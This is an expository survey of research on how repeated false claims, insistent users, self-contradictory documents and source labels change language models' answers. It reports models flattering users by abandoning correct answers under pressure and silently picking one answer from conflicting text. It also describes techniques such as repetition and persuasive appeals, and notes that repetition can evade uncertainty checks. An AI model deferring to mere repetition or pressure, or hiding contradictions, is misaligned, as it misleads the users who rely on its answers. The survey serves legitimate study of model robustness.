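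A simulation could reproduce the effect of repetition and still be unrealistic in other ways. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to predict each person's later opinion. When the researchers gave the models each person's starting opinion, the predictions of five of the six did not lean significantly in either direction. But the models changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, and in smaller steps. When the models had to infer the starting opinions from a description of the person, all six failed. A simulation that runs for many rounds carries each round's errors into the next, so even one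 that starts from real opinions may drift away from human behavior.

Simulated users also connect belief to sharing too tightly. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, gave models detailed profiles of people who had answered three surveys about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. The correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it ranged across the surveys from 0.34 to 0.61 in people and from 0.74 to 0.96 in the models. People sometimes share claims they doubt or keep quiet about claims they believe, but the models rarely did either. So if repetition makes a simulated user believe a claim more, that user will probably become too willing to share it. The models also made almost no use of information about whom each person talked to, although it helped predict the real respondents' answers.

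In October 2026, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reported how believable false claims seemed to simulated readers with and without a briefing on misinformation. It repeated part of the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o-mini, and the briefings ranked in the same order. This agreement makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both models could differ from people in the same way. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) describes its own simulated users as idealized and advises checking such simulations against human data.

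Developers of assistants, by contrast, want a chatbot to judge whether a claim is true from the evidence, regardless of how many times the claim appears in the conversation. Griffin and colleagues gave "making AI systems immune to unwanted influence" as one reason to study these effects. GPT-5-nano's flat line is therefore a good result for an assistant but a defect in a simulation. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that safety training in large commercial models may suppress human-like biases, which they count as a possible drawback of using such models.

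The experiment provides little direct evidence about assistants, because the researchers prompted every model to play a social media user. Gemma may have raised its ratings because it was imitating such a user. Running the same feeds without the role would show whether its ratings still rise.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Griffin and colleagues tested a large GPT-3 model, with about 200 billion parameters. As of December 2026, though, no published experiment appears to have repeated statements to a newer large model or a dedicated reasoning model and then collected truth ratings. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Zurich researchers tried a small one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in a pilot, but dropped it because its explanations exceeded the limit on answer length.

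The nearest evidence concerns other biases. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) measured truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are, in 4,800 judgments by eight models. Reasoning models showed less of this bias than other models, but more than people. The proposed explanation is that working through intermediate steps interrupts a habit of answering "true". Reasoning might weaken the effect of repetition for the same reason. But truth bias concerns how high a model's ratings are to begin with, and a model with low ratings can still raise them for a claim it has seen five times.

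In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama and Qwen models of about 70 billion parameters, roughly ten times the size of those in the Zurich experiment. One group of their tests covers how the form of information affects judgment regardless of content. Repetition would fit that description, but they tested the order of options instead. Changing which option came first changed the choice in 56% of cases for Llama and 66% for Qwen. Presentation can evidently still sway models of this size, but no rating experiment appears to have tested whether repetition sways these models. It is also unclear how far GPT-5-nano's result extends to larger OpenAI models, since Bouleimen and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-5 often changed its stated beliefs during long discussions.

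## A false claim repeated in the prompt or by the user

Most people ask chatbots questions and accept the answers rather than asking them to rate statements. Several groups of researchers have therefore put a false claim before a factual question, or had a simulated user insist on the claim, and counted how often the model abandoned a previously correct answer. Repeating the claim makes models do this more often, but much of the change in the conversation experiments comes from new arguments or from models deferring to the user.

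### The same falsehood, up to ten times

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, ran a simple version of the experiment on four models that are now old. They asked each model 1,000 trivia questions and kept the ones it answered correctly, which ranged from 79% for GPT-4o to 43% for LLaMA-2-13B. They then placed a false sentence before each question once, twice, five times or ten times. For example, "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey" came before a question about who directed that film (Stanley Kubrick did). The control was a single irrelevant sentence, such as one about the invention of video recorders.

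The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model still answered correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Text before the question | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 95.8 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| Falsehood, once | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| Falsehood, twice | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
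| Falsehood, 5 times | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| Falsehood, 10 times | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

The models differed greatly in how they responded to a single false sentence, which cost GPT-4o about 7 percentage points and LLaMA 47. They differed much less in how they responded to repetition. Going from one copy to ten cost every model between 20 and 25 points. GPT-4o's resistance to a single falsehood therefore gave it little protection against repeated ones, and the second copy did it more harm than the first. (Relative to the questions each model still had right after one copy, the further copies did more damage to the weaker models. LLaMA lost over half of those answers and GPT-4o a quarter.)

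Repeating a sentence word for word in the same prompt adds no evidence, so the accuracy lost after the first copy looks like repetition bias. But Fastowski and Kasneci did not repeat the irrelevant sentence, so some of the loss could come from how odd it is for a prompt to contain the same sentence ten times. They also assume that most of the wrong answers came from the planted falsehood, but do not report how many did.

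The figures above come from prompts that asked for the "exact" answer. When the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer instead, GPT-4o lost 12 points rather than 23 in going from one copy to ten, while the other three models lost nearly as much as before. About half of the repetition effect in GPT-4o thus depended on the instruction, which is hard to reconcile with a change in belief. Fastowski and Kasneci call the effect "knowledge drift", but they acknowledge that a prompt doesn't change a model's internal knowledge.

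### Why the models became more certain of wrong answers

Fastowski and Kasneci also measured how uncertain the models were. One of their measures was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over several. For a single token it is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the candidate tokens and p is the probability of each. The researchers used the ten most likely tokens at each position and averaged the result over the whole answer. Their other two measures, perplexity and average token probability, use only the tokens that the model actually produced.

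Uncertainty rose by up to 56.6% when a falsehood led a model to a wrong answer. When the falsehood was repeated, uncertainty about wrong answers fell to as much as 52.8% below its level on prompts without the falsehood. These two maximums may come from different models or measures.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model at first gives "Kubrick" a probability of 0.95 and "Hitchcock" 0.05, for an entropy of 0.20. One false sentence might change the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6. The model now gives the wrong answer, but its entropy has risen to 0.67 because the two names are almost equally likely. Ten copies might change the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95. The entropy is then 0.20 again, as it was when the model was right, because entropy measures only how concentrated the probabilities are. The fall below the entropy on clean prompts probably happens because a name that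 has just appeared ten times is easy to copy.

The averages cover different questions at each step, since more answers were wrong after ten copies than after one. This is unlikely to explain the fall. The model answered the late-flipping questions correctly through more copies, so its wrong answers to them should, if anything, be less confident.

A wrong answer is more dangerous when the model's confidence is high, because uncertainty is one of the few warning signs a developer can check without knowing the truth. When the probabilities are spread across several answers, the developer can have the software search for more information or decline to answer. Asking the same question several times also reveals uncertainty, because the answers will vary. Both checks would catch many of the errors that follow a single false statement, but they would miss many that follow ten copies of it. Fastowski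 and Kasneci conclude that uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect this kind of manipulation.

### Why a thousand copies may not be enough

The losses in the table shrink quickly after the second copy. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why, and show that on some questions no number of copies will change the answer. They gave six small open models a question followed by the same assertion repeated up to 1,000 times, with no argument or conversation.

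The explanation lies in attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier text. Attention takes a weighted average. In a simplified version, let the question and instructions have a total weight of Q and contribute q, and let each copy of the assertion have a weight of c and contribute v. After N copies, the result is

(Qq + Ncv) / (Q + Nc).

As N grows, this levels off at v. If one copy weighs as much as the question (c = Q), the copies' share of the average is 1/2 after one copy, 2/3 after two, 10/11 after ten and 1000/1001 after a thousand. In a real model, the weights also vary with distance, and the result passes through many layers. Hu and colleagues prove that the final probabilities still approach a limit, assuming, among other things, an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding word positions.

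If independent reports each multiply the odds of a claim by 4, ten of them multiply the odds by about a million, and enough of them will overcome any starting doubt. Repeating an assertion can only bring the model to a limit that depends on the question. The model's answer changes only if the asserted answer is more likely than the original one at that limit.

Hu and colleagues correctly conclude that repetition does not act as accumulating evidence, but its limited effect can still be harmful. These models sometimes answer differently after two copies of a claim than after one, which they would not do if they gave the second copy no weight.

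The theory fits the experiments fairly well. Hu and colleagues estimated the limit for each question from the models' internal calculations and used it to predict whether repetition would turn a right answer into a wrong one. At 1,000 copies, the predictions were correct 80% of the time on average. But each estimate needs a run that already contains hundreds of copies, so the method is more useful for testing the theory than for predicting from a short prompt whether an answer will change.

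They also divided the share of wrong answers after five copies of the false claim by the share after one. On questions from an earlier persuasion experiment, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.21 for all six models, so four more copies added little. On another set of questions, it was 4.25 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 0.57 for Falcon3-7B, which was misled less often after five copies than after one. Such ratios are hard to interpret without the starting rates. In Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment, going from one copy to five multiplied GPT-4o's errors by 3.7 and LLaMA's by only 1.3, mainly because LLaMA already got most of the questions wrong after one copy.

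### When a user insists

A user who insists on a false claim, besides repeating it, shows which answer they want and may offer new arguments. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user regardless of the evidence, is easy to confuse with repetition bias, but either can occur without the other. A user can cause sycophancy by saying "I think it was Noah" just once, and copies of a claim in an anonymous document can cause repetition bias even though there is no user to please.

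Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because*, compared repetition with argument. They chose easy questions that GPT-4 could answer, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale (Jonah). A simulated user then stated a false answer and, for up to three more turns, either repeated it or argued for it. In the repetition condition, the user restated the claim after the words "I believe". In the other conditions, the user gave passages written by GPT-4: logical appeals with invented facts and reasoning, credibility appeals with invented expertise, or emotional appeals.

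The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong within four turns, on questions where the user proposed a specific wrong answer.

| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 29.7 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 30.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 43.4 | 58.7 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 47.7 | 65.1 | 58.3 | 55.8 |
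| Llama-2-7B | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 83.3 |

Across five models and four sets of questions, repetition was never the most effective way to mislead a model; the logical appeal was in 15 cases and the credibility appeal in the other five. Each appeal also ended by restating the claim, so the difference between its effect and that of repetition alone is roughly what the argument added. For GPT-4, the argument accounted for most of the effect. When the user denied the right answer without proposing another, repetition misled GPT-4 on 13.7% of questions and logical appeals misled it on 50.2%.

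Xu and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "nearly immune to repetition". They report that three more turns of repetition doubled its error rate on the questions in the table, but the description still holds because the rate rose only from about 1.8% to 3.6%. ChatGPT's error rate rose from about 27% to 43%.

Some of that rise may not be due to repetition. The researchers checked the model's answer after every turn and ended the conversation at the first wrong one, so a model could not correct itself on a later turn. If random variation alone gave the model a 5% chance of answering wrongly at each check, 18.5% of conversations would have ended in a wrong answer by the fourth. The researchers kept this variation low by using a temperature of 0.2, but a comparison with four turns of small talk would have shown how much remained.

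The checks were well designed. The researchers asked the original question again and judged the model by that answer rather than by its reply to the user. They left the check question and its answer out of the conversation. In between a quarter and nearly half of its conversations, depending on the questions, ChatGPT agreed with the user but still chose the right answer in the check. An experimenter who read only the replies would have counted all of these as changed answers. The check does not remove sycophancy completely, because the user's claims are still in the context window when the model answers.

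The effect of repeating a false claim depends on how the copies are presented, not only on their number. Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the claim five or ten times under the instruction "Learn the following" and then asked a question about it. This misled the model far more often than having a user repeat the claim over ten turns. The instruction told the model to accept the text, while in the conversation the model could object after each turn.

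### Later models under pressure

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) repeated this experiment with six later models and yes-or-no questions on general knowledge, medicine and hate speech. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same through four turns, averaged over repetition and the three kinds of appeal.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
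|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more resistant, because the smaller Qwen model kept more of its correct answers on average than the larger one. But the two were nearly equal in a second set of runs, where the models also rated their own confidence. In those runs, the smaller model kept 31% of its correct answers and the larger one kept 30%. Medical answers were the easiest to overturn in most models, which is worrying because many people ask chatbots about their health.

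These averages do not isolate the effect of repetition. In the runs with confidence ratings, 62% of all flips came at the first turn, when the user had stated the claim only once. The share was 83% for Llama 3.2-3B and 19% for GPT-4o-mini, which flipped most often at the second turn. At that turn, some users repeated the claim and others gave their first argument.

The experiment provides better evidence about deference. An instruction that gave GPT-4o-mini "low self-esteem" lowered its average resistance by 19 points, although the user's messages were the same. In a separate test on questions chosen because models had given way on them before, an instruction to maintain correct answers raised its resistance from 60% to 95%. Neither instruction contained evidence about the questions, so how readily this model gives way depends partly on the role it has been given.

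*Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao et al., 2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a model answered correctly, the user either repeated the same challenge in every round or sent eight different challenges in random order. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the challenge was the same, and GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral Large changed little from round to round. Varied challenges caused larger shifts, especially in Claude and Qwen. Claude answered 85% of questions correctly at first but averaged 63% over the follow-up rounds, while GPT-4o fell from 78% to an average of 71%.

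The stable accuracy is weak evidence about the illusory truth effect, because only two of the eight challenges proposed a particular wrong answer. The other six were messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagreed, and repeating them puts pressure on the model without repeating a falsehood. The result does fit the idea that identical messages soon lose their influence.

Pressure can work on newer models too, even without repetition or relevant evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on basic facts, such as that the Earth is round. The researchers pressed the models with arguments such as that friends should trust each other or that a model cannot verify anything for itself. Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected tactics that had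 worked on older ones, but none of the five facts held up in every conversation. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship. The researchers adapted their tactics to the model's replies and counted suspended judgment as giving way, so the results show that such conversations can happen but don't measure how common they are.

Only the experiments by Fastowski and Kasneci and by Hu and colleagues vary just the number of copies. Xu and colleagues' repetition condition comes close, but the model's own replies accumulate along with the user's claims. Even when only the number of copies changes, the comparison doesn't show why repetition has an effect. A prompt that asserts something ten times may also signal more strongly what its writer wants to hear, so the model could be partly deferring to the writer. The newest large models in these tests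 of repetition date from 2024. GPT-5-nano's flat truth ratings in the simulated feed suggest that some later models are less affected, but it is a small model and the task was different.

### Long exchanges that add arguments

Repetition has a natural limit, but a speaker who argues can keep offering new reasons. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as new material accumulates in the context window. They asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had another model debate or try to persuade them for up to ten rounds, and then asked for their positions again.

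GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% when the other model concentrated on supplying information. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%. These shifts are far larger than those repetition alone caused in GPT-4, but the results are only loosely comparable. Whether a doctor should move a ventilator to another patient has no agreed answer, so a model that changes its position after a good argument may be doing what it should. But a model is wrong to conclude that Hitchcock directed *2001* because a sentence saying so appeared ten times.

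Geng and colleagues also tested how models would act, for example by having them choose a tool that implied a position. GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. After a debate, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated positions, while Claude's changed in 40.0%, more often than its stated positions. Whether a model's stated position changes is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its behavior does.

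Models also changed position when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%, generally in the direction of the text. In a smaller test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and the same share when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Reading only those 200 sentences also produced a 90% shift. Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts mainly to a text's overall framing rather than to specific information, though for Grok 4, at least, either seems to have been enough. A long text can therefore push a model toward a position through many sentences that share an outlook, even if it repeats no claim and few of its sentences address the question.

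## Contradictory statements repeated in a long document

When a prompt repeats that Hitchcock directed *2001*, the claim conflicts with what the model learned in training. To avoid this conflict, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) asked about a fictional country in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*. They put three incompatible answers into a long document and varied how often each appeared to see which one the model would give. Repeating an answer made all ten models in the main experiment more likely to give it, and most of their replies did not mention that the document contradicted itself.

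Chatbots that search the web often encounter contradictions of this kind. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a study in which searches returned contradictory documents for a quarter of general-knowledge questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

### Three capitals of Xaltruvia

The method extends the "needle in a haystack" test, in which an experimenter hides one sentence in a long text and checks whether a model can find it. Kurfalı and Östling hid three sentences that gave different answers to the same question. In one case, the sentences named the capital of Xaltruvia as Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith in turn. Other questions used the same names for a peace treaty and a biological genus. Google returned no results for any of the names, so the models should have had no prior answer, and none of the three answers was correct.

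The rest of the document was about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text on a related subject (capital cities, for example) or an unrelated one (Formula One). Each name appeared one, two or five times, and all the copies for one name came before those for the next. The researchers also varied the order of the names and their place in the document, which made 1,764 versions. The copies contained no sources or reasons.

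Kurfalı and Östling scored the models' choices in two ways. For eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, they calculated the probability of each name as the answer and counted the most probable one as the choice. They also had the models write an answer. They could use only the written answers for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, because OpenAI's service did not provide the probabilities they needed.

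### What the odds ratios mean

The results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 5 for two appearances means that the odds of a model choosing a name are five times as high when it appears twice as when it appears once, with everything else equal. The statistical model behind these ratios gives each name a weight, and the chance of choosing a name is its share of the total weight. If one appearance has a weight of 1 and five appearances have a weight of R, a name that appears five times alongside two that appear once has a share of

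R / (R + 2).

If repetition had no effect, R would be 1 and the share would be 33%. The share works out to 54% for Llama-3.3-70B (R = 2.34), 74% for Qwen2.5-7B (R = 5.64), and 97% for Llama-3.1-8B (R = 63.05).

The table shows the odds ratios for two and five appearances, each compared with one.

| Model | Probabilities, two | Probabilities, five | Written answers, two | Written answers, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
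| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 | 24.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 | 19.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 | 30.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 14.83 | 25.89 | 7.2 | 181.0 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 3.33 | 7.66 | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 12.29 | 57.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | 24.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 69.0 | 138.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 35.38 | 28.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | – | – | 1.51 (not significant) | 9.96 |

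The percentages are shares of documents and do not measure a model's confidence. A model that gives the three names probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% counts as choosing the first, just like a model that gives it 98%. A large odds ratio therefore means that repetition reliably makes a name the most probable, possibly by a very small margin. Very large ratios also exaggerate the differences between models. For example, ratios of 63 and 181 correspond to shares of 97% and 99%.

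The effect persisted when the researchers retested four of the models with other invented names, with questions about economics and sport, and with a question about who won the 2025 Eurovision Song Contest, where the candidates were France, Sweden and Italy. In these tests, five appearances multiplied the odds by between 4.67 and 56.09.

### Two copies and five

Five copies of a statement sometimes had no more effect than two. Qwen2.5-7B's odds were 5.04 times as high with two copies as with one, and 5.64 times as high with five. If each further copy had counted as equally strong new evidence, five copies would have multiplied the odds by 5.04⁴, or about 645. For Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, the ratio was lower after five copies than after two on at least one of the two measures. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the ratios, so the smaller declines may be noise.

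This flattening fits the limit that Hu and colleagues derived for repeated assertions, and people's truth ratings also rise most over the first few exposures. How early it happened varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B's ratio more than doubled between two copies and five.

The second copy can matter even more when a model already has an answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) placed one, two, four or eight copies of a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before a question. They used Pythia, a family of older research models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After one copy, the 2.8-billion-parameter model preferred the false capital to the real one in 29% of cases, and the largest model did so in 51%. After two copies, models of every size preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases, and further copies added little.

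If a system removes duplicates before a model reads them but only cuts five copies of a statement to two, most of the effect of repetition would remain in many of these models.

### Larger models

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to repetition. By the probability measure, Llama-3.3-70B appeared the least affected of the eight models, with a ratio of 2.34 for five copies, compared with 12.29 and 63.05 for the smaller Llama models. But when Kurfalı and Östling scored its written answers, the ratio was 138.5, the second highest in the table. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest ratio for written answers, although its probability ratio was higher than Qwen2.5-7B's.

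The two measures can disagree because they cover different cases. The ratio for written answers includes only documents for which the model named exactly one answer, which Llama-3.3-70B did 69% of the time. Its most probable name also matched the name it wrote (or wrote first) in only 68% of documents.

### Position, layout and the names themselves

The ratios in the table apply when the repeated name comes first, all three names are together at the start of the document, and the rest of the text is about something unrelated. Other arrangements change the ratios. Spacing the names evenly through the document reduces Llama-3.3-70B's ratio from 138.5 to about 3.2. Based on the change in its probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B's ratio falls from 63 to about 20. When the surrounding text was about a related subject, Gemma-2-9b's ratio fell by two thirds, but Llama-3.3-70B's doubled on the probability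 measure.

Position also affects the choice directly. When the names are together at the start and each appears once, Llama-3.3-70B's probabilities correspond to weights of 1 for the first name, 0.51 for the second and 0.22 for the third, ignoring any preference for particular names. The first name's share is then 58% and the third's is 13%. Repeating the first name five times raises its share to 76%, but repeating the third five times raises its share only to 38%, slightly below the 41% for the first name, which appears once.

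Other models tend to choose the name that comes last. When the names were near the end of the document and 5% of its length apart, Gemma-2-27b chose the last one 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B did so 70% of the time. But *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent bias toward earlier evidence. When Llama-3.1-8B, also tested there, summarized documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured contribution. Both results can be right, since summarizing is a different task from naming a capital, but together they count against any general rule that models favor what comes first or last.

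Even the sound or spelling of invented names affects which one a model chooses. On the question about the capital, Llama-3.1-8B's odds of choosing Zequarith were 0.08 times its odds of choosing Dralveth. Five copies were enough to overcome this, because they multiplied the odds by 63.05, bringing them to about 5.

### Answers that leave out the contradiction

Averaged over the ten models, 82.6% of written answers gave a single name without mentioning the others. Another 14.2% mentioned more than one name, and 3.1% were refusals or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9b gave a single name 98.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so least often, at 64.6%. When Qwen2.5-32B explained its choice, its reasons were inconsistent, favoring the most recent name in one arrangement of a document and the most repeated name in another.

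GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much better in a pilot with the first 50 of the 1,764 documents. They consistently identified the contradiction and usually refused to choose one answer, though these documents may not represent the rest. Kurfalı and Östling left both models out of the full experiment, partly to save money, so the odds ratios do not cover the strongest models available to them.

In their 2026 talk *Conflict Blindness*, Kurfalı and Östling distinguish this failure from hallucination, in which nothing in the context window supports the answer. Here, part of the document supports the answer, so software that checks answers against the document would approve it. For example, Yang and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B summarized documents with opposing viewpoints, the documents supported 92.5% of its statements, yet it drew on some documents much more than others.

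### GPT-5.2 and the instruction to give only a name

The same researchers tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.2, in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, April 2026). They inserted two conflicting surnames into collections of real news articles. For example, one article named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of an invented band called Cinderfax, and another named John Quellman. The collections were between about 1,000 and 25,000 words long. Each name appeared only once, so the study updates the findings on unreported contradictions but doesn't test repetition.

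The newer models almost never reported the conflict. When the two names were in different languages, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 0 of 2,400 answers about the shortest collections and 13 of 2,400 about the longest. No model gave both names in more than 1% of answers at either length.

However, the prompt told the models to "answer with only the full name", which left little room to mention a second one. Without that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 37% of its answers about the shortest collections (1,113 of 3,000), compared with 2 of 3,000 when the sentence was included. GPT-5-nano's count rose from 1 to 367, though it still reported only 12 conflicts in the longest collections. Most conflicts still went unmentioned, as Östling and Kurfalı emphasize, but the instruction evidently caused much of GPT-5.2's earlier failure to mention them. The researchers also set the models to their lowest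 reasoning effort and note that more reasoning might change the result.

Models find many more contradictions when asked to look for them. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies inserted into long technical documents. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) describes a similar gap for conflicting instructions. Models raised the conflict between two assigned personas in 96% of responses when asked whether the personas were compatible, but in only half of responses to ordinary tasks.

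In their talk, Kurfalı and Östling list three possible explanations for why a model doesn't mention the contradiction. The model may never represent the conflict internally, it may represent the conflict and then lose it, or something like repetition or position may override it. Yang and colleagues' work counts against the first explanation, at least for Llama-3.1-8B, because they detected signs of a conflict in the model's internal activity. Their work does not distinguish between the other two.

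### How language affects the choice

The April study also tested whether a statement's language affects a model's choice when each answer appears only once. The researchers swapped the languages of the two names and kept everything else the same. If a model chose the English name both times, for instance, its choice probably depended on the language rather than the name.

In the longest collections, GPT-5.2 chose the English name both times in 273 comparisons and the name in the other language both times in 29. Russian did worst, with 67 wins and 213 losses. Most of the other models also tended not to choose the Russian name, although they could generally find a name in Russian text when nothing contradicted it. Models also often favored the language of the question.

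In Östling and Kurfalı's tables, GPT-5.2's choice followed the language in 649 of 1,200 comparisons, or 54%. They write that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this seems to be a mistake, because they divide the count for one pair of languages by 1,200, the total for all ten pairs. Some of the 649 may be due to chance, since a model that picked names at random would follow the language about half the time, but chance would not produce such a lopsided result for English.

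### Choosing an answer and judging it true

Kurfalı and Östling's prompt consisted of the document, the question and the word "Answer:". They never asked the models to judge whether any of the statements was true, which is a different task from choosing the most frequent answer to a lookup question.

Preferring the repeated name may be sensible. If a document gives one name for the capital five times and two others once each, the rare names might be slips by the author. The repetition would then be weak evidence of what the author meant, though still not of what the capital is. Leaving out the contradiction is a clearer failure, at least when the user has not asked for only a name.

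The wording of a question can also completely change a model's answer while the evidence stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues showed Qwen3-14B a single false statement about a country's capital. In their usual question format, the model never gave the real capital. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it preferred the real capital 95% of the time. Kurfalı and Östling used only one prompt format, so their ratios may depend on its wording.

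Their test also differs from the human experiments in making the models choose between statements. People in those experiments rate each statement separately, so a higher rating for one does not require a lower rating for another. In a forced choice, even a slight effect of repetition can decide the answer if the model otherwise finds the statements about equally likely to be true. Asking the models to rate the truth of each statement after reading the same documents would show whether repetition has more than a slight effect.

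## Repetition against source credibility

The repeated capitals of Xaltruvia had no source attached to them, but most documents that a search system retrieves do have one, such as a government agency, a newspaper or an anonymous account. If a model gave enough weight to reliable sources, repeating a claim from an unreliable one would do little harm. Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested this on 13 models in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). Most preferred a government agency's version of a fact to a social media user's. But when the user's version appeared twice, 12 of the 13 favored it, even though both copies came from the same user.

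### Fictional facts from fictional sources

The researchers wanted facts about which the models had no prior answer, so they took 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, from an existing dataset and described each one in a table. They then made copies of the tables that differed in a single detail, which gave 7,440 pairs. In one pair, the birth date of a small business owner called Sarah Kim is October 15, 1986 in the original and August 14, 1987 in the copy. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so neither version was noticeably more plausible.

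The sources were fictional too, so that the reputations of real ones would not affect the results. Government agencies had names such as "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", and newspapers combined common American titles with invented places. Social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals had common American names. The models identified a source's type correctly at least 98% of the time.

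The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the two tables, a question such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" and the two possible answers, marked A and B. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter.

### The source preference score

Many of the models strongly favored one position, choosing the first or the second table whatever it contained. Schuster and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and measured how much the probabilities changed when they named the sources:

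source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Here A is the answer from one of the tables, and P(A) is its share of the combined probability of the two answers. A positive score means that naming the sources raised P(A).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the date in the first table a probability of 0.45 when neither table has a source. The researchers then label the first table as a civil registry's and the second as a social media user's, and the probability rises to 0.60. The registry's score is 0.60 − 0.45, or 15 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of the registry's date might rise from 0.25 to 0.38, for a score of 13 points and an average of 14 across the two orders.

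In the second order, the model would still choose the user's date, because 0.38 is less than half. The score therefore measures how much a source affects the answer, not how often the model agrees with that source.

### Governments, then newspapers, then individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall order was government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, with no clear order between the last two. Eleven of the models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instruction or replaced the letters A and B with numbers, although some models' rankings changed.

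All the models also gave more weight to newspapers with a large circulation and to accounts with many followers. This effect disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figures as article IDs, so it was not just a preference for large numbers. A source's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answers usually favored the same source as the models' choices between tables, and more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose a fact. A model's stated trust in a source therefore doesn't always predict how it uses that source.

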